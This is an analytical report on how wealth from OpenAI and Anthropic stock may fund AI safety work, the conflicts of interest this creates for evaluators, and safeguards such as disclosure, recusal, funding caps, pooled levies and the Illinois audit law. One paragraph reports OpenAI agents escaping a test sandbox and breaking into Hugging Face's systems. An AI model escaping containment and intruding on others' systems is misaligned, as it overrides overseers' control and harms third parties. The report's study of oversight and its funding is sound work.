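Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but he did not say how much each area would get. The foundation has also announced $100 million for life sciences, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million.

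Zaremba wants the OpenAI Foundation to support independent institutions that evaluate models. The foundation could then be paying organisations to judge OpenAI, and a harsh finding could lower the value of its stake in OpenAI, which funds the grants. In September the foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. He knows the technical problems well, but he has past ties to OpenAI, METR and Anthropic.

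### How much could they give each year?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money at the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders owned about 13% of a company worth $900 billion and had pledged 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
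- Anthropic's employees had perhaps $60 billion in donor-advised funds or on its way there. She scaled this up cautiously from an earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when the company was worth $350 billion.

The total is about $370 billion. If donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion across all causes, or about 6% of what Americans now give to charity. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, which hopes to advise some of these donors, uses a similar figure of $40 billion.

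Share prices have risen since May. In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The table updates her three pools using that valuation and Anthropic's offer price, assuming the foundation still owns 26%. It also shows what would happen if prices halved.

| | May 2026 | May, halved | November 2026 | November, halved |
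|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $110B | $325B | $163B |
| Anthropic's founders | $90B | $45B | $112B | $56B |
| Anthropic's employees and match | $60B | $30B | $66B | $33B |
| Total | $370B | $185B | $503B | $252B |
| Yearly giving at 10% | $37B | $18.5B | $50B | $25B |

The payout rate is less certain than the assets. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objected that rich Americans have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, even during earlier campaigns to make them give more. At 1.5%, her $370 billion would produce $5.6 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because the historical rate is a share of all a donor's wealth and hers is a share of money already meant for charity. But the OpenAI Foundation has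 so far been closer to the lower rate, since the $1 billion it approved in eight months is 0.6% of its stake. The same participant thought the estimate could also be far too low.

According to the forecast in Manifund's bulletin, AI safety funders will give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If the new donors gave the field 5% of this $37 billion, they would double its budget.

### When share prices fall

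If a field doubled its budget this way, half its money would depend on the value of the companies it watches. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just as it became more necessary.

A lab whose shares have crashed finds it harder to raise money and to keep staff whom it pays partly in stock, but its bills don't fall to match. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Zvi's estimate, and cannot cancel many of those contracts. A company in that position has a strong reason to release a model early or skip a slow test. Its employees would also have less to give to any evaluators that rely on their donations.

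Donations could fall by more than share prices. Suppose an employee has $10 million in stock and plans to keep $4 million for a house and retirement and give away the other $6 million. If the stock halves to $5 million, the employee has only $1 million left to give, which is 83% less. The value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also swings more than the share price. If the price rose by 50% and the board added the extra 2%, taking the fund's stake from 5% to 7%, the stake would be worth 2.1 times as much (1.5 × 7 ÷ 5). If the price stayed low, the fund would not get the extra 2%.

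The example in TNW's headline dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on its premises for six days. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. That money came mainly from Facebook wealth, so a crash in AI shares would probably not have stopped the investigation. The danger TNW describes will become serious only if AI wealth replaces the older money or if evaluators expand until they depend on AI wealth.

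A crash might also make AI less dangerous for a while, because labs could afford fewer large training runs. Nobody can be sure whether this would outweigh the loss of safety funding. An evaluator cannot plan several years of work around an income that might halve. Charities that sell donated shares quickly will be less exposed to a crash than those that keep them.

### Bias without a plan

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026 argued that rich donors from AI companies will support the labs' critics less readily than other groups, even if the donors are all sincere. In its account, effective altruism made AI safety a priority, which led some of its members to join these companies. The companies' success made them rich, and they now want to give money to causes they understand. They will naturally favour research that improves their employer's models, or tests that fit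 its safety policy, and few will fund a campaign to shut down their own work. Groups that suit the companies therefore grow faster, which distorts the field even though no donor has threatened anyone or asked for a particular finding.

This is much like the channelling that Jenkins and Eckert described in the civil rights movement. A commenter on the essay added that the selection begins with hiring, because people who think frontier labs should not exist rarely apply to work at them.

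Advisers could strengthen the effect. A new multimillionaire with a demanding job has little time to study nonprofits. Coefficient invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview and Astralis offer similar help. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that relationships with such advisers may matter more than knowing Anthropic employees directly. If a few advisers from the same community guide most of the gifts, thousands of donors may end up supporting the same groups.

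Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 revision of its safety policy, has acknowledged part of the problem. The revised policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that he then wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become external reviewers. A reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic shares but still depend on donations from people who do. METR avoids this by refusing gifts from frontier lab employees, but other evaluators may not be able to afford the same rule.

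In the same post, Karnofsky favoured approaches that get companies to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics took this as motivated reasoning by someone whose employer benefits from speed. It could equally be a practical judgement that companies will adopt easy safety measures and resist burdensome ones. A donor who agreed with him would have an honest reason to prefer evaluators to protesters, which makes it hard for such donors to notice that they are selecting groups less likely to slow companies down.

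### Would the employees agree with each other?

One objection is that Anthropic's employees, who number about 5,300, don't all think alike. The essay accepts that some dislike the revised safety policy and that a few may fund groups close to PauseAI, though it names no such gift. It responds that the argument requires only enough agreement to skew employees' giving overall.

For example, if 1,000 employees each gave $100,000, and 900 of them chose testing and research while 100 chose campaigns for a halt, testing and research groups would receive $90 million and the campaigners $10 million. The campaigners might have more money than before and still lose influence relative to the other groups.

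There is little evidence yet on how far the employees agree. Transformer found that nearly 30 of them had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That suggests unusually strong ties to the movement, but 30 people are a tiny part of the workforce. The first donations may also go to causes other than AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one founder planned to give to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

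Other funders could also reduce the share of safety funding that comes from the labs' money. Britain, the United States and the European Union now pay for their own AI safety work, and foundations such as Hewlett and Sloan have begun funding the field. This reply is sound if their spending keeps pace with the new fortunes, but those are so large that it would have to grow very quickly.

Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, responded to the comparison with FTX by saying that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could claw back donations Anthropic employees had made from lawfully earned shares. This difference matters to grantees, who would not have to repay money they had already spent on salaries. But a group that hires staff because it has been pledged money, as some of FTX's grantees did, could still be left without that money. Kaufman may have an interest in the matter,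 since SecureBio reviews part of Anthropic's risk reporting and could receive such gifts.

### Testing the argument

The essay's author made three predictions for the next five years:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding.
2. Groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
3. METR will grow more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

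The author would accept being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold is easy to reach. If other funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year, Anthropic's founders and staff would reach it by adding $1.23 billion, which is 0.7% of the $178 billion promised through their pledges and the matching scheme. That would show that the field depended on Anthropic's wealth, but not that the wealth had changed anyone's conclusions.

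Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be stronger evidence, although donors of every kind may prefer research to campaigning. It would be better to compare how lab employees and unconnected donors choose among the same groups. METR is a poor test case because it has decided not to take lab employees' money. That decision alone could explain slow growth, and fast growth on other donations would still be consistent with the prediction.

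### Groups that want development stopped

According to Transformer, PauseAI, the campaign group Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock. There seems to be no public record of what Anthropic employees have given them so far, and donor-advised funds would hide most such gifts.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder might turn down a protest group for other reasons, such as doubting that its methods work.

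Jaan Tallinn, who owns shares in Anthropic, provided the $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for MIRI in 2025. Owning shares in a lab therefore does not stop every donor from supporting people who want its work halted. But Tallinn became a patron of MIRI long before Anthropic existed, and he does not work at the company, so his giving is weak evidence of what its employees will do when they can sell their shares in 2027.

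## Which safeguards protect independence, and how well do they work?

Disclosing conflicts of interest to readers is inexpensive and common, but it doesn't reduce a sponsor's power over the organisation. Safeguards that remove that power are stronger, but they need money, new institutions or a law, and hardly anyone has tried them in AI.

### Disclosure

Disclosure lets other people take a conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used to publish its staff's personal ties to grantees, as it did when it announced its OpenAI grant in 2017. In August of that year it stopped doing so by default, and it removed most of its older disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons: the organisation had changed its view of what was worth sharing, and some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly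 on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff must still report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant.

A grantmaker's former partner may reasonably not want the relationship described on a public website. But without public disclosure, outsiders have to trust that the funder handled the conflict properly. Readers of Open Philanthropy's announcement of its OpenAI grant could see the funder's close ties to the lab and judge the grant accordingly. Open Philanthropy could have protected most people's privacy by publishing the type of relationship without names, though readers might still guess who was involved at a very small nonprofit.

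AEF-1 is a shared standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, and its checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left a lab or are about to join one. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR prepared its November review of the company, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist question. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. He also criticises AEF-1 for letting evaluators' donors hold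 undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which was the main issue in the dispute over METR.

Even full disclosure of a conflict of interest may not help readers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people who know about an adviser's conflict still discount the biased advice too little, and that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate because they have given a warning, or may do so to offset the discount they expect.

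*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while their partners saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the number filled in. Partners earned money for accuracy, but advisers earned most if their partners guessed far too high. When advisers kept this incentive secret, 33% gave biased advice. When they had to reveal it, 67% did, and the partners' average overestimate rose from 14 dots to 100.

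The result changed when advisers could choose between that incentive and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the incentive that created a conflict, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose it. The partners of advisers who faced disclosure were also more likely to estimate correctly. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when people can still avoid the conflict. An evaluator who must make job discussions public may put them off until a review is finished. A nonprofit that depends on Coefficient has less choice about its conflict, so it is more like the advisers in the first experiment.

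Psychologists disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias in settings where professionals are expected to put clients first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that the experiments more favourable to disclosure made lying unrealistically easy to detect, whereas real bias is often unintentional. This objection applies well to AI safety, because honest and biased evaluators can both defend a range of views about a future model. But evaluators have reputations and expert critics, unlike the advisers in the dot experiment.

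Evidence from psychiatry is also discouraging. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, reported that the American Psychiatric Association had adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy for the experts revising its diagnostic manual. Nearly 70% of the task force had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition. The policy did not prevent this increase, though it may not have caused it.

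Small changes can make disclosure more useful. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which 52% of people followed bad advice from a conflicted adviser. This rose to 81% when the adviser disclosed the conflict, partly because refusing the advice now felt like an accusation. People felt less pressure when someone else told them about the conflict privately, and they gave the advice less weight when they could compare it with unconflicted advice. For AI safety evaluators, a public register of interests run by an outside body would provide the warning from someone else. The comparison would require another evaluator with different funders.

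### Recusal and limits on shareholdings

Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. Recusal resolves a conflict for a single decision by excluding the conflicted person. According to Open Philanthropy's published summary of its process, each grant investigator keeps a list of financial interests and relevant relationships, such as those with relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team then identifies the "material conflicts" and decides how the investigator must handle each one, which may mean telling the other approvers, having an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdrawing completely.

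Whether an investigator with a conflict of interest withdraws depends partly on whether anyone else could do the work. An investigator whose close friend runs a biosecurity group can withdraw if a colleague also knows biosecurity, but may otherwise have to stay involved, with a reviewer overseeing the work. The protection is therefore likely to be weakest in small specialist fields, where friendships between funders and grantees are also hardest to avoid. Open Philanthropy rejected a ban on grants to people its staff know, saying that a ban would make it miss some of its best opportunities.

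Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or trade on confidential information. They must report any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot refuse. These rules stop staff from using their position to profit quickly, but the trading ban does not by itself require anyone to sell shares they already own. The policy covers the private interests of staff but not the investments of the couple whose money they give away. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a stricter rule, which bars its members from having any financial interest in the company.

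Recusal takes up a second person's time and leaves some of the first person's knowledge unused. Partial recusal is a compromise. Transformer bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly but lets them write about the wider industry. According to Bak-Coleman, an expert with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion of American heart-treatment guidelines but not vote on the recommendations affected. The expert can still persuade the people who vote. Outsiders cannot see Coefficient's internal lists, so they cannot tell how often its staff withdraw. Coefficient could show this without naming anyone by publishing a yearly count of recusals and independent reviews.

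### Refusing, capping and saving money

An organisation can also prevent a conflict of interest by refusing the money that would cause it, as METR does with gifts from frontier labs and their employees. Refusing the money removes that sponsor's financial influence, but it may make the organisation more dependent on its other sponsors.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a looser rule. It takes no cash from frontier labs, but it accepts free use of their models and donations from current and former lab employees who are not executives, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, co-founded the think tank to promote independent audits of frontier labs. AVERI says it does not intend to become a major auditor itself, though it plans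 some pilots.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include Coefficient and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would probably benefit if audits became common. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money. This safeguard is useful, but a donor who provided 49% would still be very hard to replace.

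A formal cap on lab income is stricter. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of the organisation's annual revenue. FAR.AI could therefore lose all its lab income and keep at least 90% of its revenue. The cap does not apply to its other philanthropic donors.

A cap on donors would cost much more. MATS received $20.0 million of its $20.9 million in 2025 cash donations from Coefficient and Good Ventures. If it had limited them to 25% of the total and its other donors had given the same $0.9 million, it could have accepted only $0.3 million from them, and its total would have fallen by 94% to $1.2 million. A group in that position can aim for a cap over several years, but it probably could not survive imposing one at once.

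Suppose a group spends $2 million a year on ten staff and has $1 million in reserve. The table shows what happens if it loses a donor who pays 70% of its budget, compared with one who pays 25%.

| | Donor paid 70% | Donor paid 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income lost | $1.4M | $0.5M |
| Yearly income left | $0.6M | $1.5M |
| How long the reserve covers the gap | About 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Extra giving needed from the other donors | 233% | 33% |
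| Staff the remaining income can support | 3 | 7 or 8 |

The first group has less than nine months to more than triple its other donations, so its director has a strong reason not to offend the donor. To have two years, as the second group does, it would need $2.8 million in reserve, or almost 17 months of spending. The example assumes that the other donors stay, but several may leave together if they rely on the departing donor's judgement or money.

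Reserves helped Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, keep working when its revenue fell. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. It still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at that rate if it could spend them all. The tax filing does not explain the fall, but it may reflect the timing of large grants, since Coefficient made a much bigger one the following year. Even with its reserves, Redwood still depended on a large funder.

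A multi-year grant can also protect a group's independence if the donor pays early. A group with three years of money in its account can publish a finding the donor dislikes long before it must ask for more. A promise of later payment offers less protection, as FTX's grantees discovered. A donor that pays early gives up some control, because it cannot easily withdraw from a project that goes badly. Short grants put more of the risk on founders. The same newsletter describes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, living on savings between six-month funding cycles.

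### Changing who pays and who chooses

None of these measures stops a lab from choosing a lenient evaluator. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl makes this objection to proposals for private auditors that compete for labs' business. Scholl compares these auditors to credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Government certification did not prevent this, because strict agencies lost customers immediately, while lenient ones faced penalties only years later.

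Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Many of these authors work for organisations that already test AI or would benefit from more audits, so they have a stake in the auditing they support. But they also want to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors, which could reduce business for some of those organisations. The table compares several alternatives with the audits that Illinois will require.

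| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary common pool | Labs | The pool's managers | Labs can stop paying |
| Compulsory levy | Labs | The body that runs it | It probably needs a law |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A public body | Politicians can cut it |
| Insurance | An insurer | The insurer | Policies may cover only part of a catastrophe |
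| Illinois audits | The lab | The lab | The lab can look for a lenient auditor |

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common pool. An independent nonprofit would select and pay the evaluators, and rotate those who worked with a single company for too long. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

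The sums look affordable. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and 0.05% of that would be $400 million over the life of the contracts, more than five times what METR raised in six months. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, should start the fund, and the labs could then influence who ran it. The fund would also become the evaluators' dominant funder, and an evaluator its managers disliked might have few other sources of money.

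A levy would make the payments compulsory, so a lab could not punish a harsh report by leaving the pool. It would still need managers whom the labs could not appoint or remove. Random assignment would prevent those managers from sending a favourite evaluator to a particular lab. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports using these measures together, though it did not test central payment alone. Labs would also have to give assigned evaluators the same access they now give to evaluators they trust.

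Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees at the time. A publicly funded institute does not have to please donors or labs to get money, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has interests of its own. The institute also needs labs' cooperation to test unreleased models.

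The evidence for these alternatives is limited. Brundage and colleagues recommended research rather than endorsing any one model, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must check whether the company has met its obligations under the law and assess its internal controls.

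The law defines independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The auditor may still accept a fee for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must also show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

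In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns that stake, the definition would probably bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but the rule on financial interests would apparently let it audit OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The rule would also seem to let a nonprofit audit Anthropic when the nonprofit's donors own Anthropic shares, because the donors' interest is not the auditor's own. A regulator or court might read the law more broadly. None of the criteria that the law firms describe limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one lab, or stops its staff from joining the lab afterwards.

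The audits will still strengthen evaluators' position. A lab can end a voluntary arrangement after a harsh report, but in Illinois it would have to hire another auditor. The replacement might be more lenient, however, and much of any auditor's work would be checking whether the company followed its own safety framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the accountability "real, if modest" and recommends that other states set standards for the frameworks. Without such standards, a company can pass an audit by following a weak framework.

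### Are there enough qualified people?

The main objection to strict rules is that too few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and the companies often hire the best evaluators. NetChoice, a technology industry group, says that nobody has established standards or licences for the audits that legislators want to require.

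The more widely a rule applies, the more it shrinks the pool. Suppose there are 300 specialists and each of four labs has ties to 30% of them. A rule that bars people only from judging labs they have ties to leaves 210 specialists for each lab. If the ties are statistically independent, a rule that bars anyone with ties to any of the four leaves about 72 (300 × 0.7⁴). The narrower rule keeps far more expertise, but it lets people with a stake in one lab judge its competitors. The heart guidelines' compromise would suit these cases, because it would let such people advise on a competitor without deciding the conclusion.

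Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division of work. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, while specialists could take part if they disclosed any shares they held. Someone who had recently left a lab could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might become a front for a specialist with a conflict of interest who did most of the work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings would help, because it would make the lead personally answerable for them.

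Brundage told Kahn that auditors could also combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, universities and safety nonprofits. No one person would need every skill, and checking whether a company followed its own procedures does not always require someone who has trained a frontier model. The proposal is more convincing for audits of records and security than for judging whether a new model might deceive its developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a Redwood researcher who says it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the settings tested. Losing the few people who understand those problems could do more damage than keeping them with a disclosed conflict.

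Limits on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client are also hard to meet with so few customers. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier labs would need at least ten equal clients to keep each one at 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. If there are too few frontier labs for that, auditors would need other work or a higher limit.

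The shortage is a good reason to avoid blanket bans on people with past ties to labs. It is a much weaker objection to a levy or a common pool, because changing who pays an evaluator does not disqualify anyone. Stable funding could ease the shortage by letting evaluators offer longer contracts and better pay to people who would otherwise join a lab.
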